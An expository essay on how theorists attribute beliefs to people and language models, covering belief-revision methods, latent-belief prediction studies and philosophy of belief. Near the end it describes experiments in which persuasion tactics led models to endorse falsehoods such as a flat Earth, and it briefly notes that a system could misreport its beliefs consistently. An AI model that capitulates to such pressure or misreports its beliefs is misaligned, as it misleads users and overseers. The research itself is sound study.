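Nittka and Booth call a conclusion safe if it holds in every possible explanation of the record. To test whether Ruth must have believed something at some point, the theorist adds it to the list of things she did not believe then and runs the algorithm again. If the altered record has no explanation, the conclusion is safe. To test a belief she had at the start, the theorist first adds an opening entry in which she hears something trivially true.

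If the framework is right and the record omits no messages, several conclusions about Ruth are safe. Her core rules out Mrs Hill being in two places. After hearing about the lights, she believed that Mrs Hill was not in Spain, and she changed her mind when she heard otherwise. The prediction about the correction is also safe, because under every explanation she returns to exactly the beliefs she had before she heard about the shop.

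Ruth may not have ended up believing that somebody was at home. She may have taken the lights as a sign that Mrs Hill was in, and therefore neither in Spain nor at the shop. The news that Mrs Hill was at the shop would then have given Ruth no reason to think that anybody was at home. This explanation fits the record just as well and is arguably more natural, but it attributes a stronger initial belief to Ruth, which is the only reason the method does not select it.

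The theorist cannot even safely conclude that Ruth believed the lights were on. They recorded what she said about somebody being at home, but not whether she accepted the message. Her core might rule out the lights being on, and she might have thought somebody was at home for another reason. The theorist could settle this by asking her.

The preference for attributing little can also make the theorist withdraw too many beliefs. Suppose that Ruth had responded to the news about the lights by saying that somebody was at home and that the power cut was over. The algorithm puts both beliefs in the same layer, and *f* skips the whole layer when she hears about Spain. The theorist would then stop attributing to her the belief that the power was back, although Mrs Hill's whereabouts have nothing to do with it. Lehmann and Magidor noted that, in general, exceptional cases do not inherit the normal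 properties under rational closure. If penguins are birds that don't fly, it no longer follows that they have the other features of normal birds.

Minimising change instead of belief would give different results. Booth and Nittka compare their method with one by Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, which reconstructs how the world developed from partial reports about it. Under that method, reports of p, q and r at three successive times imply that all three were true throughout, because this requires no change. If Ruth instead hears p, q and r in turn, Booth and Nittka attribute each belief to her only once she has heard it. This is more cautious, since she may have thought p unlikely before hearing it.

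A mistake about the core can make nearly every other attributed belief wrong. An example from Nittka and Booth might describe a passenger who believes that his train is on time. Someone tells him that it is late, and the theorist does not catch his reply. The passenger then hears that the station bar will be full if and only if the train is late. The algorithm assigns him no core belief because none is needed, and it concludes that he believes the train is late and the bar will be full. But if his belief that the train is on time belongs to his core, he believes that the train is on time and the bar will not be full.

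Nittka and Booth conclude that hardly any conclusions are safe, even under their strict assumptions. The most reliable ones are about what the core contains. Adding entries before or after the record can only make the weakest core stronger, so it never overturns a core belief the theorist has already attributed, but inserting an entry in the middle can overturn one. The theorist can also combine several records that begin from the same state, which is practical with identical copies of a program.

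Even a complete list of the system's beliefs after every message may not reveal its core. Someone who hears three compatible pieces of news and believes them all may have an empty core, or may hold the first piece so firmly that nothing would change her mind. The theorist can find out which only by telling her something that contradicts the first piece.

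## Testing whether attributed beliefs predict new behaviour

Booth and Nittka's algorithm reconstructs a starting state for Ruth that fits everything in her record. But the algorithm keeps changing the state until it fits, so the fit is weak evidence that she had those beliefs. The characterisation also predicts that a correction would make her believe again that Mrs Hill is in Spain. This prediction is a better test, because nobody used her response to the correction to build the characterisation.

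Like Armstrong and Mindermann, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder warns in *do llms have beliefs* that bizarre enough attributions can fit any behaviour. Suppose a system gives sixteen yes-or-no answers about a patient. There are 65,536 possible patterns of answers, so a theorist could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 65,536 slices and assign one pattern to each. Whatever the system answers, a single number in that range would fit. But the first fifteen answers wouldn't help the theorist predict the sixteenth, because they leave two slices, one for each possible answer.

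To test a characterisation, the theorist has to build it from some of the responses and predict the rest before looking at them. This is awkward with people, because an earlier question can influence a later answer. It is easier with a language model, which can answer each question in a new conversation with no memory of the others.

### Sixteen answers about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on nine language models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case involved a yes-or-no fact the model did not know. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile (for example, a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure) and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify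 the werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each model gave sixteen outputs per case. Three were about likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were decisions with instructions about how likely the disease had to be before the model should act. Smolin and Wilder worded these instructions in three equivalent ways:

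- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Take or decline a bet that gains 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he does not.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a real case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains 2*p* points on average and loses 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when *p* is above one third. The same threshold applies to the other two wordings. Smolin and Wilder repeated all three with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

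### From a latent belief to a choice

Smolin and Wilder assign each case one number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They read it as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. It is a latent belief, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the theorist infers it from many responses. For each yes-or-no decision *a*, where *a* = 1 means acting, they assume that

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*).

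The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is zero when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The numbers α and β depend on the decision prompt but are the same for every patient.

Suppose that α is 1.4 and β is 2 for the screening decision. The model is equally likely to screen or not when 1.4 + 2 logit(*z*) is zero. This happens when logit(*z*) is −0.7, so the decision threshold is a latent belief *z* of about 0.33. If *z* is 0.6, its logit is 0.41, the sum is 2.21, and the chance of screening is 90%. If *z* is 0.2, the chance is 20%. A larger β makes the chance change more sharply around the threshold. With α = 7 and β = 10, the threshold is still 0.33, but the model almost always screens when *z* is 0.6.

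The formula prevents *z* from being a code for arbitrary behaviour. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so raising *z* can only make each action more likely, whereas in the scheme with 65,536 slices, a slightly larger number could turn any answer from yes to no. They also treat the sixteen outputs as independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* has to account for any correlation between a model's answers about a patient. Finally, they require the model's stated probability to equal *z* on average, which gives *z* the scale of a probability.

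They estimated α and β for each prompt from about 64% of the cases, used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and kept 20% for the test. For each test case, they inferred *z* from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. As a simplified example, suppose that *z* can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely at first. The model recommends screening, with α and β as above, but declines a bet for which α is −1 and β is 2.

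| Latent belief | Chance it would screen | Chance it would decline the bet | Chance of both | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 98% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 73% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 15% | 14% | 15% |

Suppose a third decision has α = 0 and β = 2. The chance of acting is then 6%, 50% and 94% at the three levels of belief. Weighting these by the last column gives a predicted chance of 47%, which the theorist can compare with what the model does.

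### Strong and weak models

In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder predicted all thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases that the model responded to differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed the models' ranking on a general index of capability.

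The strongest models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever *z* passed a threshold. The weaker ones were more likely to act as *z* rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Neither a second latent number per case nor a more flexible curve than the formula noticeably improved the predictions for any of the nine models. If these models had used one quantity to state probabilities and a different one to make decisions, a second number should have helped.

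*z* might measure how alarming the patient's profile looks rather than a belief, since an alarming profile would make a model give higher probabilities and recommend more screening. The fitted thresholds are some evidence against this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models with plotted thresholds, they were close to the thresholds in the instructions. A vague sense of alarm would not explain why the model changes its behaviour near a 20% belief when told to use a 20% threshold, and near 5% when told to use 5%.

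Smolin and Wilder also discarded any case in which a model failed to give all sixteen outputs in a readable format. This made little difference for most models, but they kept only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so its score does not cover the rest.

### New wordings and new subjects

In the main analysis, the theorist has already seen how the model responds to each prompt in other cases. Smolin and Wilder made the test harder by withholding a whole wording. They estimated the formula from two of the wordings, for example the stated thresholds and the costs, and used it to predict the bets. They needed a formula that would apply to a prompt the theorist had never seen, so they used

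logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold implied by the instructions and α and β are the same for all wordings. They also estimated it from two domains and predicted the third, and then withheld a wording and a domain together.

For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, except that predictions of Werewolf decisions from the likelihood answers alone accounted for less. For weaker models, accuracy was much lower than in the main analysis. A theorist can therefore predict a weak model fairly well after watching it respond to bets, but cannot work out how it will bet from how it responds to costs.

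This happens because weaker models often had a higher threshold for taking a bet than for making an equivalent decision worded differently. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 60% but declines a bet that pays 2 to 1, which by its own figure would gain 0.8 points on average. If it reliably declines such bets unless its latent belief is above 0.7, a theorist can still predict its choices with one belief per case, but not by assuming that it maximises its expected payoff. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such a model is irrational, since it might be risk-averse.

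### How good a measure is one stated probability?

Asking the model to state its belief would be easier than collecting sixteen answers about every case. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the model's stated numerical probability alone with predictions from all its other outputs. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the other outputs' improvement over guessing. If the other outputs scored 0.90 on the concordance index, where guessing scores 0.50, 90% would mean a score of 0.86 from the stated probability alone. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly worse measure of the latent belief, and that belief was itself less closely related to what the models did.

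A good measure of a latent belief need not be a good measure of whether that belief is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This favours stated confidence as a measure for theorists who want to predict behaviour.

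### Separate lines of reasoning from one model

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and chance affects what they write, so two runs of the same model on the same patient can reason differently and reach different beliefs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

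About half of the variation among a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Smolin and Wilder predicted responses in one branch of reasoning from responses in another better than by guessing, but evidence from the same branch usually gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin. A theorist who averaged over all the branches might therefore attribute a belief that none of the runs had.

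Instructions can have a similar effect. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, surveyed language models about human nature, knowledge and the world. Telling a model that it was a philosopher changed its answers on few of the 119 positions in one survey, but a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion changed them on more than half. Someone who attributed beliefs to a model without that prompt would make many wrong predictions about a model that had received it.

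### Bets against stated confidence

Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and say that other kinds of task still need testing. Some earlier results are much less favourable. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence about future events drawn from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model picked the side favoured by its stated or measured confidence in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often picked the wrong side in most of theirs. Nearly all the models had bet on the right side of a fair coin toss, so most of them understood the task.

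If models moved their estimates part of the way towards the market's after seeing the odds, that could explain smaller bets, but not bets on the opposite side. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 45% might lower its estimate to 55%, but it should still bet on yes because 55% is above 45%. Random variation is a better explanation when the two figures are close, since a model that says 47% on one occasion and 43% on another will switch sides of the market's 45%. It does not explain the cases in which models bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

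The models' bets were consistent across two different aims. Pal and colleagues asked them to maximise either the money itself or its logarithm, which penalises large losses more heavily. The direction of each model's bets under the two aims had a correlation of about 0.9. A theorist could therefore predict one set of bets well from the other, but badly from the models' stated confidence. The bets seem to depend on something stable other than the belief the models reported.

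Their other two experiments found weaker mismatches. In one, models could use a search tool if unsure of the answer to a trivia question. In the other, a user told the models their answer was wrong. Models generally searched more and gave in more readily when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and some models showed none in the search experiment. Models whose confidence matched their accuracy better were hardly more consistent in their actions.

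*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models gave informative estimates of their confidence but kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that always answers is easy to predict, but knowing its belief doesn't improve the prediction, so β in Smolin and Wilder's formula would be close to zero.

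These results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to, because the two kinds of study measure success differently. A model might take the 2-to-1 bet only when its belief is above 0.7. If it states probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in four cases, it takes only the last two bets. Its stated probabilities rank its decisions perfectly, so it passes the main test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. But all four bets were worth taking at those probabilities, so it was wrong half the time by the standard Pal and colleagues use.

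Part of the conflict remains. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models also did well when the theorist had to rely on the instructed thresholds, and their stated probabilities predicted their bets. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong models for their time, did not reliably do better than much smaller ones. The newer models may be more consistent, or it may be harder to bet consistently against a market than to decide about a patient. No model appears in both studies, so we cannot tell from these results which explanation is right.

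### What a stated probability leaves out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any roughly rational agent could believe the model's stated probability and act as the model does, rather than whether the model acts as that probability recommends. The test's only assumption about what the agent wants is that it cares only about its action and the patient's true state. This rules out the empty explanation that the agent wants to do whatever it does.

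They derive two conditions. The first is that the stated probability must reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is accurate on average, but it is the same for every patient, while the diagnoses partly separate the ill from the healthy. The model must therefore have used information that it did not report.

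The other condition requires the model to shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. The first condition is not enough alone, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would satisfy it. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent with the stated belief.

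They tested four models on four medical tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though by varying amounts. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5–6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly satisfied the second condition, six were compatible with a weaker version of it, and only one clearly violated it.

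*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which shares an author (Wilder) with this study, repeats the first test using the latent belief instead of the stated probability. For the most capable models, the decisions carried little information about the outcome beyond what the latent belief already provided. The two studies use different models and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that some of the failure comes from how a model reports its belief. For example, a model that rounds both 26% and 34% to 30% when reporting them would fail the first condition even if it acted sensibly on the unrounded figure.

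Passing these tests would not prove that a model has the belief. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same limitation, because it would recover whatever belief the system was pretending to have. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that language models believe anything. That dispute depends partly on whether having a belief is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

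### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

A system's probabilities can also conflict with each other, however it acts. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients have high blood pressure, and gives those patients a 50% chance of disease and the others 10%, it should give a patient picked at random a 30% chance. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' estimates averaged out this way and found errors well above those of an ordinary statistical model. The models that did best on the decision tests did not reliably do best on this test. A theorist can therefore use a model's stated probability to predict its action without assuming that the model combines probabilities correctly.

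In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied how language models change their probabilities when they receive evidence. Bayes' theorem determines the new probability from the old one and from how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Depending on how the evidence was given, the models either changed their probabilities almost as the theorem requires or seemed to use a rule of thumb they had learned. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

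If a model's assumptions are wrong, an answer that is inconsistent with them can be closer to the truth than a consistent one. Suppose a model gives a disease a 10% chance and thinks that a test is positive for 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem gives 67%. But if the test is really positive for 30% of healthy people, the right answer is 25%. A model that answers 35% is inconsistent with its own figures but much closer to the truth. A theorist who took those figures as its belief base and Bayes' theorem as its generating rule would predict its next answer badly. They would do better to use the 35% directly, or to look for a rule that produces it.

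Other studies find that consistency improves with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that, among models not yet trained as assistants, larger and more capable ones update their probabilities more closely in line with the theorem. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same clear question repeatedly, but models given extra training on a narrow task often did. Researchers often use such models to study dangerous behaviour, and a belief attributed to one from a single answer may not predict even its next answer to the same question.

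Agreement between answers is better evidence that the same belief produced them when they come from separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model that has just said there is a 70% chance of rain can see that answer when someone asks about the chance of a dry day. It can subtract to get 30%, so the agreement may only show that it can do arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models mostly kept to the rules of probability within a single conversation, but that probabilities from different conversations frequently broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to one.

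## Deciding what to revise when an expected belief is not expressed

A failed prediction shows that something in the theorist's account is wrong, but seldom shows what. Suppose Colin, an accounts clerk, says that invoices over £500 need approval and that the invoice in front of him is for £620. The theorist puts both beliefs in Colin's base and uses the generating rule to derive the belief that this invoice needs approval. But when the theorist asks, Colin says it doesn't need approval.

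If Colin had merely not mentioned approval, the theorist could have asked him about it. But he denied it, so the theorist has to change something. The prediction depended on the two beliefs, the rule, and the assumptions that Colin was paying attention, said what he thought, and still believed what he had said a minute earlier.

### Seven possible revisions

| Revision | Next test | Result that would support it |
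|---|---|---|
| Change the belief base | Ask about a £620 invoice from another supplier and a £900 invoice from this one | He says that only the first needs approval, so he seems to make an exception for this supplier |
| Weaken the generating rule | Tell him that parcels over 5 kg go by courier and that this one weighs 7 kg | He fails to conclude that it goes by courier |
| Posit a slip or failed retrieval | Show him a similar invoice when he is less busy, or just after mentioning the limit | The error disappears |
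| Posit insincerity | Ask about an invoice that he has no reason to hurry through | His answer changes with his interests |
| Split his beliefs into fragments | Ask the same question in a policy meeting and at the payment screen | He is consistent in each place but differs between them |
| Allow that he changed his mind | Ask him again what the limit is | He gives a new limit and applies it to other invoices |
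| Stop attributing a belief about the limit | Predict his decisions with and without that belief | The belief does not improve the predictions |

The theorist can often narrow the list by reading Colin's two statements back to him and asking how they fit with his answer. He might say "Oh yes, it does need approval", which suggests a slip, or "But that's a standing order", which suggests an unstated exception. His explanation may be wrong, though, like those of the shoppers who chose stockings by position, and the question hints that he has made a mistake. It is safer to test the explanation on another invoice.

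A limit on the number of steps explained Tom's uncertainty about Nadia's car, but it is little help here because the argument is so short. If Colin is insincere, his actions may reveal what he believes. For example, a clerk who splits the bill into two invoices of £310 probably does believe that the limit applies.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Dennett once held that when a prediction fails, we look for a missing belief or an unusual desire before we question the system's rationality. We suppose that the person did not hear, doesn't know English, or wants something else. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people often don't do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

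Dennett held that some errors cannot be explained in terms of beliefs. In a passage that Stich quotes, he wrote that intentional explanation puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He accepted that we do predict lapses, for instance that a chess opponent will forget about a knight once the queen moves. But he thought that giving such a prediction rigorous support would turn it into a prediction from the design or physical stance.

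Each of them seems right about part of the boy's error. If the boy believes that he has counted out the right change, that belief explains why he hands it over. His wrong total doesn't need to be explained by another belief, because he may simply have miscounted. The theorist can therefore credit him with one false belief about the change without revising the beliefs about coins attributed to him.

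Stich's objection is harder to answer if Dennett's view forbids saying that a believer has missed a consequence of his beliefs. Stich imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. The astronaut may have miscalculated by hand because the computer was down, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. These are ordinary explanations, and each describes someone who fails to believe what follows from his other beliefs. Psychologists who study reasoning errors describe their subjects in the same way, and Stich argues that their hypotheses would make no sense if applied to an ideally rational believer.

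We do not accept every lapse so easily. Stich contrasts two factory workers after an accident. Oscar, an engineer, had data that entailed an equation any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But the entailment depended on a theorem that nobody proved until six months later, so we excuse him. Otto's job was to order an evacuation when a red light flashed. He claims that he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. We would suspect that he was lying or had some hidden motive.

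Colin's case is more like Otto's, because anyone who compares £620 with £500 can see what follows. The theorist should look for an unstated exception or a motive before blaming his reasoning. If Colin had needed to add up fourteen items to reach £620, an adding mistake would have been a better first guess.

Stich explains the difference by our habit of measuring other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. We readily accept the kinds of mistake we know we make, but become reluctant to attribute beliefs to someone whose inferences are very unlike ours. This habit works well enough for judging clerks but is a poor guide to a machine, which may often make harmless mistakes that no person would make.

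### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, what she says or understands on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar. Similarly, a theorist can say that Colin has the belief and the rule, but that something interfered when he answered.

Dennett argued that such errors should be kept out of the description of what someone believes. He compared a theory of belief that allowed a fixed level of error to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. People do make illegal moves, but that is no reason to change the rules. The comparison is less convincing for a generating rule, because a theorist has to discover how Colin reasons, whereas the rules of chess do not depend on how well anyone plays.

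A theorist can also use the distinction to defend a bad characterisation against any evidence. If Colin passes nine out of ten large invoices without approval, the theorist can still insist that Colin believes in the limit and keeps making mistakes.

The pattern of errors offers some protection against this. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a puzzle by the psychologists Wason and Johnson-Laird about four half-covered cards. Students had to say which cards they must uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The correct answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 students got it. The most common mistakes were to choose only the card showing a circle on the left, or to choose both that card and the one showing a circle on the right.

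The students could choose among 16 possible selections of cards, and careless slips should have scattered their answers across many of them. Their errors clustered instead, so they probably approached the puzzle in a similar way. But the clustering does not show whether they lacked a logical rule or had it and did not apply it to cards. To find out, one would have to give them a puzzle with the same logic but different material.

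A theorist who wants to blame performance should therefore name the interfering factor, say how often it causes errors, and then remove it. Suppose the theorist says that noise is distracting Colin and that in a quiet room he would slip only once in twenty invoices. If he gets four or more out of ten wrong in a quiet room, that counts strongly against the explanation, because an error rate of one in twenty would produce such a result only about once in a thousand tests.

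### Beliefs in separate fragments

Colin might give the right answer whenever he explains the policy to new staff and the wrong one whenever he processes payments. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, sets out three ways to explain people who say one thing and act as if they believed another. The first is to credit them with both beliefs and call them irrational. The second is to divide their beliefs into fragments, each of which may be consistent. The third is to say that something other than a belief guides the action. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such states "aliefs" and takes them to be unconscious and more basic than beliefs.

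Other philosophers have developed David Lewis's idea of fragmented beliefs. Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful to a believer who picks up false beliefs easily, because an error in one fragment does not spread to the rest. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a person's information with a table showing what she can use for each purpose. For example, someone may be unable to name an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one, because the information is available to her for the second task but not the first.

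A table of this kind describes Colin well. One row would show that he can use the £500 limit to explain the policy, and another that he cannot use it to approve payments. He may have had both premises available for describing the invoice but not for deciding what to do with it. That would answer the objection that the premises can hardly have been in separate compartments, since he stated both moments before he denied the conclusion.

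A theorist can account for any set of contradictory answers by positing enough fragments and giving each answer its own. The explanation has content only if the theorist says beforehand which situations call on which fragment. Some philosophers also think that theorists posit fragments too readily. Thompson reports arguments by Greco and Horowitz that, when someone believes something while believing that she ought not to, it is better to fault her rationality than to divide her mind into fragments.

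Thompson argues against adding new kinds of state, because the reasons for adding one would justify adding many others and existing categories may already cover the difficult cases. A person can sincerely judge one thing while holding an unexamined standing belief to the contrary. In his view, that conflict alone does not require a new kind of state. A theorist would therefore consider whether an unexamined belief about payments explains what Colin does with his hands before concluding that something other than a belief guides them.

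### When there may be no definite answer

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that whether someone really believes something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, retell several of his examples. In one, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and works out another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. In another, a man is slowly forgetting the name of his old friend Konstantin. At first he can recall it with effort, later he can only pick it out from a list, and eventually even that becomes difficult.

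According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to match, more or less closely, a typical pattern of actions, feelings and thoughts. Ben matches part of the pattern for believing the bridge is closed and part of the pattern for believing it is open. Once we have listed what he is disposed to do, say and feel, there is nothing left to discover about what he believes. This differs from partial confidence, because Ben isn't taking a chance on whether the bridge is open.

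Moore and Botterill reply that these cases have different explanations, and that calling them all "in-between" hides this. The man still has Konstantin's name in memory but has increasing trouble recalling it. Ben, half asleep, may have failed to use what he had learned and acted on an old belief or a habit instead. They defend the view that beliefs are internal representations, and point out that a representation can be present without influencing every action.

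A theorist who can't see inside Ben's head can still use these distinctions, because they lead to different predictions. A hint should help with Konstantin's name, while coffee or a road sign at the end of Ben's street should help with the bridge. Schwitzgebel could agree with this and count these facts among the dispositions that need listing. His verdict seems most reasonable when such tests have found no pattern. If Colin flags some large invoices and passes others, and the supplier, place and time of day don't explain which, a list of what he tends to do is more accurate than either "he believes there is a limit" or "he doesn't".

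The theorist may even decide that no belief about the limit is worth attributing. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a unity condition, under which attributing beliefs is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose Colin recites "invoices over £500 need approval" whenever someone mentions the policy, but the limit affects nothing else he does. Attributing the belief to him then unifies nothing, and we can predict his behaviour just as well by assuming only that he has learned a sentence.

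### Language models that abandon well-established claims

Language models can take back claims that nobody would expect them to doubt. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make them give up five: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose claims that many other beliefs depend on, though they considered the one about Madrid less central.

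Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure:

- They argued that the model was only repeating its training data and did not know that the claim was true.
- They appealed to friendship and trust, and asked the model to take a risk with them.
- They held the model to its earlier concessions. If it had accepted 50% confidence in one claim, they told it to accept the same for the next.
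- They criticised the way the model was arguing instead of answering its arguments.

None of this was evidence against the particular claim. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement. They did not count a model that admitted it could not be certain but kept affirming the truth, or one that was explicitly speaking hypothetically.

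They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five conversations for each model and claim, and found ways to make every model give in. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough for the earlier models, usually within three to eight turns. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

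Some of the newer models resisted those appeals. They rejected the premises, or held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. A sceptical argument worked better on them. A model would concede that it could not validate its own reasoning without arguing in a circle, and then that it had no justification for rejecting any specific claim. The most resistant models gave in only after the researchers described the models' own habits of argument to them. At the point of giving in, a model could have said that it could not answer the argument but still believed that 2 + 2 = 4, but none did.

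Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the five claims were not core beliefs of these models under the conditions they tested. They do not conclude that the models have no core beliefs. One failure in five conversations was enough to count, so the results do not show how often models give in. The results also leave open whether the five claims had some special protection, since a model might have abandoned a less important claim much sooner. The researchers did not test people with the same conversations. Their description is inconsistent about whether each conversation stopped once the model gave in, so it is hard to tell how often models later returned to the truth.

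The models may not have changed their beliefs. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have been accommodating the user, following instructions, losing track of what it had said, or reasoning from a supposition. They told models to adopt the false claim and not merely entertain it, but a model could pretend without saying so, as in role-play. In one prompt, they told the model to drop all caveats and state plainly that the true claim was false. Obeying such a prompt is very weak evidence of what the model believes.

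A theorist could look for effects of the supposed new belief elsewhere in the model's behaviour. If a model that has agreed that the Earth is flat still gives the usual flight time from Sydney to Santiago when someone asks for help with a trip, it has probably not revised much. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives in, and varying the conversation's framing while keeping the argument the same.

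The study also poses a problem for Booth and Nittka's method, in which no starting state can explain why a system would reject a message and later accept it.

### A belief's strength and its stability

Someone can be confident of a claim and still give it up easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures confidence and stability separately. In its example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its equally strong belief about Paris.

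They define the stability of a belief *P* as the proportion of the other claims the model does not disbelieve that leave *P* above a threshold:

stability of *P* = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) is above *t*) / (number of claims *x*).

Here Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest probability the model gives to any claim it is counted as believing. If there are 40 such claims, and the probability of the belief about Oslo stays above *t* given 34 of them, the belief's stability is 0.85. Dies and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For conditional probabilities, they apply the probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

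Researchers tested 12 models on claims about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Strength typically accounted for 39–47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, since the same claims tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across different models.

They also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar strength, asked the model whether each was true, and then had a user disagree three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, with medians of one to three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below in one. Their measure counts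 rises in support as well as falls, so a belief that became stronger under challenge would count as having moved.

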